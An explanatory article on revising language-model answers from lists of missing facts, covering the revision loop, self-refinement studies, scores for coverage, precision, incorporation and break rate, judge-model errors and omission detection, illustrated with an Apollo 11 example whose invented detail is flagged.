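# Revising a language model's answer from a list of missing facts: coverage gained, invented detail and consistency

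## How an answer is revised from a list of missing facts

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often give answers that are correct but leave out things the reader needed. One way to fill the gaps is to compare the answer with what a full answer should contain, list the missing facts, and give the model that list with a request to rewrite. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 10 percent of 159,134 real queries to ChatGPT were requests for revision. Some of those users say what they want fixed, while others only ask for something better, and models handle the two kinds of request very differently.

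### The loop

The model first writes an answer, the draft. A checker then goes through the expected facts, meaning the items that a full answer should contain, and notes which of them the draft omits. Those notes are the missing-fact list. The model takes in the question, the draft and the list together and writes a new answer, which can serve as the draft for another round. In symbols:

y(t+1) = M(x, y(t), f(t))

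Let x be the question, which stays the same throughout, and M the model. The draft after t revisions is y(t), so y(0) is the first answer. The list of facts missing from y(t) is f(t), and the model uses it to write the next revision, y(t+1). The list is also indexed by t because each revision makes it out of date, and the checker then has to check the new draft.

This equation is shortened from one in *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023). The original also includes a prompt with a few worked examples of drafts, feedback and improved drafts, and M receives all the pieces joined into a single text. In the paper's experiments, the input also included every earlier draft and round of feedback, so that M would not repeat old mistakes. Lee and colleagues instead put the feedback into the user's next message. In both methods, M writes the whole answer again rather than inserting sentences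 into the old one, so the procedure does not guarantee that the contents of y(t) will reappear in y(t+1).

The list can be very plain. In RefineBench, the checker answers yes or no to about ten questions about the draft per problem, and each question answered no is turned from "Does the response accurately...?" into the instruction "The response should accurately...". A prompt in *Rubricon* (2026) has a model return a short name for each missing piece, one sentence on the specific information, and one on why it matters. The prompt excludes style and padding, and it allows an empty list when the answer already covers the question. *Ask Before You Answer* (2026) describes a longer form, with up to twelve concrete edits that each include the actual facts, plus a note of which parts of the draft are correct and should stay.

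### How much the model is told, and by whom

In self-refinement, the model gets no outside feedback and must find the faults itself. RefineBench leaves the list f(t) empty and instructs the model to keep refining if there is room for improvement and to stop if there is none. In Self-Refine, the model writes f(t) itself by criticizing its own draft.

In guided refinement, the model is told which expected facts the draft lacks. In partly guided refinement, it is told only some of them. Lee and colleagues give the model feedback on a chosen ratio of the N items in a checklist, which comes to N × ratio items, rounded down. With ten items and a ratio of one half, the model receives feedback on five and has to work out the other five without help. This resembles most real feedback, since a user who complains about an answer rarely lists everything wrong with it.

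The checker can be the model that wrote the draft, a different model, a person, or a program that compares the draft with a reference. A program is enough when the expected items are particular words that it can search for. In RefineBench, OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 checks each answer against a checklist. Most of the checklists began as reference answers, which three models, including GPT-4.1, turned into yes-or-no questions that the researchers then reviewed. The information the checker is given seems to matter more than which model it is. GPT-4.1 was also one of the models tested, and it improved far more when it revised from lists of missing items that GPT-4.1 had drawn up using the checklist than when it reviewed its own answer without the checklist.

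### A worked example

Suppose the question is what happened on the Apollo 11 mission, and the checker has a list of ten facts the answer should include. The facts are real, but the draft and the revision are made up for illustration.

1. The mission lifted off on 16 July 1969.
2. A Saturn V rocket launched it.
3. The lunar module was the Eagle.
4. The Eagle landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969.
5. Neil Armstrong was the first person to walk on the Moon.
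6. Buzz Aldrin followed him onto the surface.
7. The landing site was in the Sea of Tranquility.
8. Michael Collins stayed in lunar orbit.
9. The crew brought back about 21.5 kilograms of lunar rock and soil.
10. The crew splashed down in the Pacific Ocean on 24 July 1969.

The draft, y(0), covers facts 1 to 6:

> Apollo 11 lifted off on 16 July 1969 on a Saturn V rocket. Its lunar module, the Eagle, landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969. Neil Armstrong was the first person to walk on the Moon, and Buzz Aldrin followed him onto the surface.

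The missing-fact list, f(0), has the other four:

> - The answer should give the landing site, the Sea of Tranquility.
> - The answer should mention that Michael Collins stayed in lunar orbit.
> - The answer should mention that the crew brought back about 21.5 kilograms of lunar rock and soil.
> - The answer should mention the splashdown in the Pacific Ocean on 24 July 1969.

The model then writes the revision, y(1):

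> Apollo 11 lifted off on 16 July 1969. Its lunar module, the Eagle, landed in the Moon's Sea of Tranquility on 20 July 1969. Neil Armstrong was the first person to walk on the Moon, and Buzz Aldrin followed him onto the surface. The two men spent about six hours outside. Michael Collins stayed in lunar orbit. The crew splashed down in the Pacific Ocean on 24 July 1969.

The revised answer includes three of the four listed facts but still omits the rock and soil. The model also removed the draft's mention of the Saturn V, though nobody asked it to, and invented a six-hour duration for the moonwalk, which lasted about two and a half hours. A reader who counted only expected facts would see an increase from six to eight and call the revision a success.

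### Early history

In Self-Refine, a method Madaan and colleagues published in March 2023, the same model drafts an answer, then criticizes and rewrites it for up to four rounds, with no extra training. They tested it with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points. The task most similar to revising from a list of missing facts was writing a passage that used 20 to 30 given concepts. The model looked for the concepts it had left out and then added them. The share of concepts covered rose from 44 to 67 percent with ChatGPT and from 15 to 45 percent with GPT-4.

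Mathematics scores barely changed, with GPT-4 going from 92.9 to 93.1 percent. ChatGPT's feedback on 94 percent of its solutions was that everything looked good. A wrong step in a neat-looking calculation is harder to spot than a missing word. Specific feedback worked better than vague feedback. When ChatGPT had to reverse the sentiment of a review, it scored 43.2 with specific comments, 31.2 with generic ones and zero with no feedback.

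In October 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues objected in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some earlier gains depended on the answer key. Experimenters had used the right answer to decide when to stop, so the model never revised an answer that was already correct. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on grade-school math problems rose from 75.9 to 84.3 percent. Without it, accuracy fell to 74.7 percent after two rounds of self-refinement, and on a test of commonsense questions it fell from 75.8 to 41.8 percent. GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 also lost accuracy. Huang and colleagues attributed these losses to the models' inability to judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

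Huang and colleagues also objected that the original prompt in the concept-coverage task, unlike the feedback, never made clear that the passage had to include every concept. When they added that requirement to the first prompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo covered 81.8 percent of the concepts at the first attempt, more than Self-Refine had reached after all its rounds. Running self-refinement on these better drafts then lowered coverage to 75.1 percent. This matters for missing-fact lists because a gain from revision may only show that the first prompt was badly worded. Anyone who already knows what the answer must contain should try asking for it in the first prompt.

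In 2024, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues surveyed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and tried to explain its conflicting results. They found no study in which a model improved its answers on general tasks using feedback it had produced from prompts alone, except on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. For example, a model asked to list politicians born in New York can verify each name separately. Revision worked when reliable feedback came from an outside source, such as a code interpreter or a search engine. It also worked after training on large sets of feedback, often more than 100,000 examples. They thought the bottleneck was producing the feedback, since models could generally act on feedback that was sound.

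A list of missing facts from a checker with a good reference is that kind of reliable external feedback, so the survey gives some reason to expect guided refinement to succeed. The RefineBench results, from a year later, are consistent with this. But Kamoi and colleagues also separated two questions that are often confused in such results: whether the final answer is better than other methods would have produced, and whether revision improves on the best first draft the model could have written with the same information. Testing a system that searches the web only when correcting can answer the first question but not the second, because the system could have searched before drafting. The same caution applies when the checker has a reference answer and the drafting model does not, because part of the gain comes from the reference.

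Newer models are somewhat better at revising their answers unaided. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Gemini Pro. Self-refinement improved the pooled results of the five models on every benchmark. The clearest gains were on logic puzzles with easily verified solutions, where it removed about two-thirds of the errors on average. These results weaken the 2023 objection for checkable problems but not for open-ended answers, because the study did not test long-form writing or summarization, where a list of missing facts would be most useful.

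### Three ways a revision can fail

The model may leave a listed fact out of the revised answer, as it did with the rock and soil in the example. Weak models do this even when the feedback is correct. When Madaan and colleagues gave Vicuna-13B, a small open model from 2023, correct feedback written by hand, it often repeated its old output or produced an imaginary conversation instead. Stronger models from that year had less trouble following instructions. In a manual review of failed revisions of code and mathematics, only 6 percent of the failures occurred because the model misapplied good feedback. The rest occurred because the feedback misidentified where the error was or proposed the wrong fix.

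The model may add a false fact on its own, as it did with the six-hour moonwalk, or because of a bad entry on the list, since a model that follows instructions well will also follow a wrong one. Bad entries are more likely if the checker acts as though it must find something missing. To prevent this, the prompt in *Rubricon* includes a warning that the gaps left in a thorough answer are usually speculative. A checker that looks only for expected facts will also miss the moonwalk error in the next round, because its list has nothing about how long the men were outside.

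The model may also lose a fact that was correct. The annotators' guidelines in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) call this a regression, meaning that the revision addresses the complaint but breaks another important part of the answer. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open-weight models review their own answers without outside feedback. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 381 wrong answers to math problems and spoiled 44 right ones. The net gain was large, but those 44 were 19 percent of the answers it had originally got right.

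Revision is more likely to harm a good draft, which has more correct content to lose and fewer errors to fix. Phi-4-reasoning-plus initially answered 1,220 of the same 1,319 problems correctly, then corrected 27 wrong answers and spoiled 31 right ones, a net loss of four. These rates do not apply to guided refinement of longer answers, because Zhang scored short answers that are either right or wrong and the models had no list of missing facts. A longer answer can also lose a single fact and keep all the others, as when the Apollo revision dropped the rocket, and that kind of loss is harder to notice than a wrong final number in a calculation.

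## Scoring a revision: facts gained, lost and invented

A revised answer can gain some facts, lose others and contain invented ones, and a single quality grade combines all three. To measure them separately, researchers check each expected fact and each claim in the answer.

### Coverage, precision and groundedness

Coverage, which many papers call recall, is the share of expected facts that an answer contains:

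coverage = expected facts in the answer / all expected facts

This version treats every fact as equally important and as either present or absent. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, use a finer one for reports by research agents, which are systems that search the web and write up what they find. Each expected fact has a weight w for its importance. A judge model, meaning a language model that does the checking, gives the fact a score s of 1 for full coverage, 0.5 for partial coverage and 0 for none:

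coverage = sum of (w × s) / sum of w

Content a report should avoid, such as misinformation, has a negative weight. The denominator is the sum of the positive weights only.

Either people or a model can set the weights. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) have a model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central the fact is to the topic. They rescale both ratings from 0 to 1 and combine them. If the two count equally, a fact with a 5 for relevance and a 3 for salience has an importance of (1 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.75.

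Coverage takes no notice of anything outside the list of expected facts, so a false addition does not lower it. Precision does that job:

precision = true claims / all factual claims in the answer

Precision alone favors answers that claim very little. The single sentence "Apollo 11 lifted off on 16 July 1969" has a precision of 100 percent but covers one fact in ten.

Groundedness replaces truth with support from a source:

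groundedness = claims that the source supports / all factual claims in the answer

Much of what papers call precision is groundedness, because a program can compare a claim with documents but cannot directly check whether it is true. Jafari and colleagues label each claim as supported, contradicted or not supported by the pages a search returned. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and "not supported" was the most common label for every model and dataset. Many of those claims may be true, since the search could have missed the right page.

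A score also depends on which claims go into the denominator. Chen and colleagues report both groundedness and citation faithfulness. Citation faithfulness considers only claims that have a citation, so an invented detail without one lowers only the groundedness score. On one set of questions, first drafts from OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research scored 63.6 percent for faithfulness and 28.8 percent for groundedness.

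### Scoring the Apollo revision

Two more scores compare the revision with the draft:

incorporation rate = listed facts that the revision adds / all listed facts

break rate = covered facts that the revision drops or weakens / all facts the draft covered

For the Apollo 11 example, the scores are:

| Score | Draft | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 6 of 10 (60%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Precision | 6 of 6 (100%) | 8 of 9 (89%) |
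| Incorporation rate | – | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Break rate | – | 1 of 6 (17%) |

The revision makes nine claims, of which eight are expected facts and one is the false claim that the moonwalk lasted six hours. If the model had given the correct length, precision would have been 9 of 9. Groundedness would still have been 8 of 9 if the checker's ten facts were the only source, because none of them gives the length of the moonwalk.

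The 20-point rise in coverage depends on weighting all the facts equally. If the rocket had a weight of 4 and every other fact a weight of 1, the draft would score 9 of 13 (69 percent) and the revision 8 of 13 (62 percent), so the same rewrite would lower coverage.

Chen and colleagues define the last two scores slightly differently. A listed fact counts as incorporated only if the revision covers it fully, and any fall in a fact's score counts as a break, even from full to partial coverage. Their rates therefore make the model look worse than a simple count of facts present and absent would.

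### The break-even condition

Suppose a draft covers m expected facts and the missing-fact list has k more. With an incorporation rate of i and a break rate of b, the revision adds ik facts and loses bm:

net change = ik − bm

Coverage rises only if this number is above zero, which means:

b < ik / m

In the Apollo example, the revision gains 0.75 × 4 − (1/6) × 6 = 2 facts overall, and coverage would have risen as long as the revision lost fewer than half of the draft's facts. Longer drafts can lose a much smaller share. If a draft covers 12 facts and the model adds 90 percent of the listed facts, b must stay below 0.9 / 12, or 7.5 percent, when the list has one fact. With four facts on the list, the limit is 3.6 / 12, or 30 percent.

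A short list is therefore riskier than it looks, because the model still rewrites the whole answer. With one fact on the list, the revision can gain only that fact but may lose several that were already in the answer. The research agents that Chen and colleagues tested had average break rates far above 7.5 percent when the feedback concerned one missing item.

The condition assumes equal weights, no partial credit and no unlisted gains. With unequal weights, the total weight of the added facts must exceed the total weight of the lost ones. Partial credit makes the limit less strict if studies count breaks as Chen and colleagues do, because a fact that falls from 1 to 0.5 counts as a full break but lowers the score by only half a point. The true loss then lies between bm / 2 and bm. Unlisted gains are expected facts that the model adds without being told. If there are u of them, the net change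 rises to ik + u − bm.

A similar equation describes repeated rounds. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) treats the chance that an answer is right after each round as the sum of two parts: the chance that it was right and stayed right, and the chance that it was wrong and the model fixed it. The same reasoning works for coverage if the checker lists every missing fact in every round. Let c(t) be coverage after t rounds:

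c(t+1) = (1 − b) × c(t) + i × (1 − c(t))

If i and b stay the same from round to round, coverage settles at i / (i + b), whatever the first draft's coverage. A draft that starts above that level loses coverage on average. When i is 0.9 and b is 0.3, coverage settles at 75 percent. Cutting b to 0.075 raises that to 92 percent.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Calculating precision requires deciding what counts as one claim. Usually, a model splits the answer into short statements, searches for evidence on each one, and labels the statement.

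*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a procedure for extracting claims from an answer. For each sentence, Claimify first removes unverifiable content, such as opinions. If the sentence is ambiguous and the context does not settle its meaning, Claimify sets it aside. Otherwise, it rewrites what remains as separate claims and adds missing context in brackets, so that "John has called for peace" becomes "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

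One study compared four methods of extracting claims, all running on GPT-4o, on answers from Microsoft's Copilot. Depending on the method, between 89 and 99 percent of the extracted claims followed from the original text. The methods differed far more in how much of the checkable information they captured. VeriScore had the highest share of claims that followed from the text, at 99.2 percent, but captured only 56.1 percent of the checkable information. DnD captured 92.2 percent, but about one in nine of its claims did not follow from the text. Claimify captured 87.6 percent, and 99.0 percent of its claims followed from the text.

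When scoring revisions, missed information is the more worrying extraction fault, because an invented detail that is never extracted as a claim cannot lower precision. Jafari and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both base their claim extraction on VeriScore, but they use it with other models and texts, so it may miss less there. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) used a different splitting prompt and found only three missing claims in a hand check of 410 claims from 15 answers.

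The opposite error is extracting a claim that the answer never made. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) examined 50 sets of claims that a small model had extracted from biomedical answers. Twelve sets split one fact into redundant pieces, eight ran several facts together, and three contained an invented claim. The paper notes that the next step usually labels invented claims as unsupported. That label still lowers the answer's score for a claim it never made. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) recommends discarding any claim that the original sentence does not support.

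No rule determines when to stop splitting claims. As Metropolitansky and Larson point out, a claim that California and New York banned plastic bags divides into one claim per state, but someone could also extract "California exists". Where the splitting stops affects the score. The Apollo revision has a precision of 83 percent if each of its six sentences is one claim, 89 percent with the nine claims above, and 90 percent if "the two men went outside" and "they stayed about six hours" are separate. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* found the same effect in real data, where different splitting methods gave the same set of biographies different precision scores. Scores for a draft and its revision are comparable only if the same method split both.

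Very small claims can also lose their meaning. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." Without the year and the exclusion, the population figure is hard to check. But if the whole sentence is scored as one claim, a wrong year makes all of it false. TriQua checks the parts together but scores them separately, so an answer with the wrong year loses one point out of three. It also counts repeated parts only once, since a splitter that attaches the same context to two claims would otherwise inflate the total.

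On 157 biographies by ChatGPT, TriQua's scores correlated at about 0.9 with scores based on human labels, whichever of five models did the checking. The two rival methods did nearly as well. But the average error for a single biography was about 8 percentage points, not much less than the 11 points the Apollo revision lost. Some of the error may cancel out when the same method scores both versions, but automatic precision is still better suited to comparing averages over many answers than to finding one invented detail in one answer.

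### What judge models get wrong

To measure coverage, we instead check whether the answer contains a given expected fact. Searching for matching words is unreliable. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) gives the example of an answer that calls the film director Federico Fellini "Il Maestro" and mentions a Bergman who is not Ingmar Bergman. A word search would miss Fellini and wrongly count the other Bergman as a match. A judge model handles paraphrase better, but when it receives a long reference and a long answer together, it may match a reference fact to the reference itself or overlook small details.

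Language models judge more accurately when they check one fact at a time. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 18 models decide whether long research reports met single criteria. They averaged each model's accuracy on met and unmet criteria, so that guessing would score 50. In June 2026 the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 94.7, about the same as the human reference of 94.5. GPT-5.4 scored 91.4, and the small Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.6, barely better than guessing.

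The stronger models made two main kinds of mistake. They accepted partial evidence as meeting the whole criterion, which in a revision loop raises the coverage score and keeps a missing fact off the list. They also added requirements that the criterion did not contain, such as a particular wording, which puts unnecessary entries on the list and can make a harmless paraphrase look like a lost fact.

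Judge models make many more errors on difficult criteria. In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) sorted criteria into an easy set and a hard set by whether four judge models agreed on them. GPT-4o scored 84.4 on the easy set and 56.0 on the hard one. OpenAI's o3 had the best score on the hard set, 84.8, but it was also one of the two models that supplied that set's labels, which probably helped it. Gemini 3 Pro, which didn't have that advantage, scored 83.0. Pan and colleagues also found that judges were more accurate when they scored one criterion at a time instead of a whole checklist, and when they explained their reasoning.

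Even a small error rate in the judge can add a lot to the measured break rate. If the judge misses a random 5 percent of the facts present each time it reads an answer, about 5 percent of the facts it found in the draft will seem to have disappeared, even when the revision keeps them all. That is two-thirds of the 7.5 percent the earlier example allowed.

Chen and colleagues checked for this problem by having two of the researchers review 30 expected facts that their judge, GPT-4.1-mini, had marked as covered in the draft and broken in the revision. The two agreed with at least 95 percent of the judge's verdicts on both versions, so most of the breaks it reported were real. But they reviewed only facts marked as broken, so they could not tell how many losses the judge had missed.

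Asking the same judge several times removes some of the random error. Peng and colleagues found that most of the benefit came within three to five votes, and that voting could not fix mistakes the judge made consistently. Adding a different judge helps less than expected because different judges often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared fast language models with Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities. On graded criteria, the judges agreed with one another more than with people. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if their errors were independent.

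Peng and colleagues had a more hopeful result: the errors of their three leading judges overlapped by only 16 percent on research reports. The two findings may be compatible, since Peng and colleagues used stronger models and plain yes-or-no criteria, while Rao and Callison-Burch singled out the most confident errors. Judges may also agree on graded criteria partly because they share a tendency to grade more strictly than people do. Agreement between two judges does not replace having people check a sample.

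### A test with deliberately damaged answers

Some researchers skip the individual facts and ask a judge which of two answers is better. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend tested how well this works for revisions. They took 500 difficult questions, mostly on programming, mathematics and logic, with answers by o3. Gemini 3 Flash then made four faulty versions of each answer, 2,000 in total, by reversing a cause and its effect, swapping one name or number for another, inverting a piece of logic, or deleting a crucial detail. In one deletion, a database command that should remove inactive users loses its condition and removes every user.

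Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B, tried to repair the answers with and without a short message that explained the fix. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each repair had worked. The message raised Gemini 3 Flash's success rate from 86.3 to 95.6 percent. It raised Qwen3-8B's rate from 42.7 to 77.9 percent according to the paper's text, or from 49.2 to 80.8 percent according to its tables. The tables' figures match the averages across the four kinds of damage.

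The deletions are the closest match to a missing-fact list. Feedback on them raised the larger model's success rate from 85.0 to 94.9 percent and the smaller one's from 47.5 to 79.1 percent. The larger model hardly needed to be told what the missing detail was. In a smaller test with 100 questions, it repaired 94.6 percent of the deletions after a message that pointed out the gap without filling it, 90.2 percent after a message that only called the answer wrong or incomplete, and 84.0 percent without feedback.

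The judge then compared the two repaired versions directly. For the larger model's repairs of deletions, it preferred the version written without feedback in 37.5 percent of cases and the version written with feedback in 28.7 percent, and called the rest ties. That preference could be reasonable where both versions had fixed the fault, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked only at cases where the feedback version had fixed it and the other had not. The larger model had 205 such cases across all four kinds of damage, and the judge chose the fixed version in 54.6 percent of them. The judge did better with the smaller model's answers, choosing the fixed version in about 81 percent of 574 cases.

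The judge could detect a missing detail. When it compared an original answer with a copy that differed only by the deletion, it chose the original 98.7 percent of the time. It went wrong when the two answers also differed in other ways, as two full rewrites always do. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that revisions without feedback made more changes to style, and they think the judge favored them for their style.

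A model also seems to judge less reliably when an answer's fault is one it needs feedback to fix. When Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of answers by the smaller model, it chose the repaired one 87.7 percent of the time if it could fix the fault unaided, and 72.2 percent if it had needed feedback. This is a problem for any system that uses one model to both revise and judge, because the gaps the model misses while writing are also harder for it to detect when comparing answers.

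A repeat of the experiment used 1,000 complaints from real conversations. Feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 70 to 89 percent and the smaller one's from 26 to 53 percent. In 215 cases, the larger model dealt with the complaint only in its feedback version, and the judge preferred that version in just 34 percent of them.

The results from real conversations are much less certain than those from the damaged answers. The researchers used Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect) to measure how well the judge agreed with humans on whether a repair had worked. Kappa was 0.81 for the damaged answers and only 0.24 for the real complaints. The judge's verdicts also determined which 215 cases went into the comparison, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may be cases where the feedback version had not fixed anything.

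The success rates also leave out much of what a break rate would show. The judge was instructed to look for new errors, so some of the answers it rejected may have fixed the original fault but lost something else. The human annotators said they could not rule out that a repair had damaged another part of the answer, because the answers were too long and too technical.

### Which scores to report together

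A study of revision should report coverage before and after, the incorporation rate, the break rate, and precision or groundedness for both versions. Coverage shows whether the answer became more complete, and the two rates show whether a small gain came from adding few facts or from adding many and losing nearly as many. Of these scores, only precision can reflect an invented detail such as the moonwalk.

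A study should report raw counts alongside percentages, because a break rate of 10 percent is good when the list has four facts and bad when it has only one. It should also name its judge model, describe how it splits claims, and have people check facts the judge marked as kept as well as those it marked as lost. It can report a judge's overall preference between the two versions in addition to these scores, but not in place of them.

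## Making the list of missing facts

In the Apollo example, the checker started with ten expected facts, but most questions come without such a list. The checker must work out what a full answer should contain before it can identify what the draft omits. If a missing fact isn't on the checker's list, the revision probably won't add it.

### What the checker compares the draft with

| Compared with | What the checker can find | What it cannot find |
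|---|---|---|
| A reference answer or expert rubric | Any expected fact that the draft omits | Facts that the reference or rubric also omits |
| A source document | Anything in the source that the draft omits, needed or not | Facts outside the source |
| Pages from a search | Facts on those pages, including recent ones | Facts that the search did not return |
| Its own knowledge | Widely known facts | Private facts, very recent facts and many obscure ones |

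The list is easiest to make from a reference answer or rubric, because the checker only has to look for each expected fact in the draft. But the list can be no better than the reference. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, missing facts made up 56 percent of all discrepancies, material or not, though clinicians may have left some out on purpose.

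When no reference exists, models can help build one. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, had four models answer each question, then split the answers into facts and kept those that search results supported. This gave about 71 reference facts per question on average, far more than most users would want in one answer.

A list that one model writes in a single attempt is likely to have gaps. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, gave models 15 words and a simple rule, such as containing a double letter. Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters had F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.77 when they judged one word at a time, but only 0.26 to 0.48 when they listed all the words that fit. (F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.) Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score for the full list from 0.67 to 0.98. That method needs a rule to apply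 to each word, and no such rule determines what belongs in an answer to an open question.

A checker with the source document can see everything the draft could have included, but most of it doesn't belong in the draft. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) compared 2.9 million sentences from hospital records with clinicians' summaries of the same stays. By GPT-5-mini's labels, the summaries directly stated the content of only 5.9 percent of the sentences and indirectly reflected another 30.5 percent. A list of everything absent would be useless, so the checker also has to estimate importance.

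Pages from a search have the same problem, and they may also be wrong or incomplete. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) develops methods for this kind of checking, but they assume that the pages contain all the key information. If a page contains misinformation, the checker may list it as a missing fact.

A checker that relies only on its own knowledge is the easiest kind to set up but also the hardest to trust. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gives a prompt for a medical checker of this kind. The model takes a question and an answer and returns each harmful omission with an explanation, a level of harm and a confidence from 0 to 1. The prompt allows an empty list but also includes an instruction to be assertive and look for even the smallest omission, which probably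 encourages false alarms. Such a checker may detect that a common drug warning is missing, but it can't take a patient's allergy into account unless the question mentions it.

Knowing what kinds of omission to look for helps with any comparison. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), all ten experts found incomplete answers when they evaluated systems that answer questions about scholarly papers. Some answers missed the main point or ignored a whole section or paper. Others had incomplete definitions, incomplete references or gaps in a timeline, or explained an idea without giving the procedure or parameters. Subtle omissions could be as harmful as major ones because the answer still looked informative enough.

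### Why an omission is harder to find than an error

A checker can look for errors by questioning each statement in the draft, but to check for a missing fact, it has to think of the fact first. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* argues formally that even a reviewer with perfect judgment can judge only the candidate facts it names, so it cannot be sure that nothing is missing unless it can name every candidate or knows how many facts there should be.

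The same paper tested this with lists of words that fit a definition. The researchers added two wrong words to some lists and removed two right ones from others, then asked models to repair them. Qwen2.5-7B caught 71 percent of the wrong words and restored 10 percent of the missing ones. Qwen2.5-14B caught 86 percent and restored 15 percent. The 72-billion-parameter version restored 38 percent, but it also proposed an average of 5.5 unsupported additions to each complete list. Some of those may have been valid synonyms missing from the reference dictionary.

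The test with explicit rules avoids that doubt. In that test, GPT-5.1 found 64 percent of the missing words but also proposed additions to 54 percent of the complete lists. After subtracting this false-alarm rate, its advantage was 9 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The corresponding advantage for wrong words was 30 points.

Language models can struggle to identify what is missing from a text even when they have the full original. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of 71.2 out of 100 across poems, number sequences and code changes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1-mini also looked for lines inserted into poems, and each scored about 99.5. On lines deleted from poems, they scored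 73.5, 32.8 and 30.2 respectively.

Fu and colleagues think the cause may be attention, the mechanism that relates each part of a model's input to the other parts, because a gap contains nothing to attend to. Placing a visible marker at every gap raised scores by 35.7 percent on average, but a checker cannot mark the gaps in a draft without already knowing where they are. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, so omissions may be harder to find in a nearly complete answer.

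### An early detector: HaluQuestQA

Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) built an early detector that found sentences with incomplete information without using a reference answer. They first had experts in seven fields mark faults in 698 question-answer pairs, creating the HaluQuestQA dataset. The answers came from Reddit users and GPT-4. Both generally scored well for accuracy and relevance, but their main weaknesses were incompleteness and unhelpful references and examples.

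The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on the experts' comments about completeness. The resulting detector labels each sentence of an answer complete or incomplete and gives a reason for each incomplete one. It identified the exact incomplete sentence in 37 percent of test cases, compared with 24 percent for the same model without this training and 25 percent for GPT-3.5. In another 24 percent, it chose a neighboring sentence. With only about 50 test cases, the lead over GPT-3.5 amounts to about six cases.

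The detector also invented web references in about 20 percent of test cases, probably because the experts had cited web pages in the comments it learned from. To reduce this, Sachdeva and colleagues generated 20 outputs for each answer and kept the most consistent one:

1. Write down each output's sequence of labels, such as complete, incomplete, complete.
2. Score each output by the share of the 20 that have exactly the same sequence, and keep only the outputs with the highest score.
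3. Take each word of a remaining output's reason and count how many of the remaining reasons contain it. Average the counts over all the words, and choose the output with the highest average.

Suppose 12 of 20 outputs mark only the second sentence of the Apollo draft as incomplete, and no other sequence is as common. Those 12 score 12/20, or 0.6, and go on to the third step. One output's reason is "omits the landing site", and the counts for its four words are 10, 12, 10 and 10, an average of 10.5. Another has the same reason followed by two words of an invented reference that no other output contains. Its average is (10 + 12 + 10 + 10 + 1 + 1) / 6, or 7.3, so it ranks below the first.

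This selection halved the share of cases with invented references to about 10 percent, but it cannot remove a mistake that most of the outputs repeat. Human annotators still judged most revisions that used the detector's feedback more complete than the original answers.

### Identifying a gap, then verifying it

Agreement among outputs is more useful when something outside them can confirm the result. *Knowing What's Missing* (Jain and Garimella, December 2025) added such a check. Its method is for judging whether a source passage contains enough information to answer a question, but the same steps could be used to judge whether a draft is complete.

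Llama-3.1-8B first writes five hypotheses about what information is missing, with some randomness so that they differ. A second program turns each hypothesis into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and selects the hypothesis whose vector is most similar on average to the others. GPT-4o then looks for the supposedly missing information in the passage. If it finds the information, the passage counts as sufficient; otherwise, the information is still considered missing.

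The method correctly answered 78.8 percent of questions about BBC articles, compared with 66.9 percent for the better of two simpler methods. On HotpotQA, where most questions only require finding stated facts, its lead was less than one percentage point. Verification corrected up to 37 percent of the errors that remained after the first stage, depending on the dataset.

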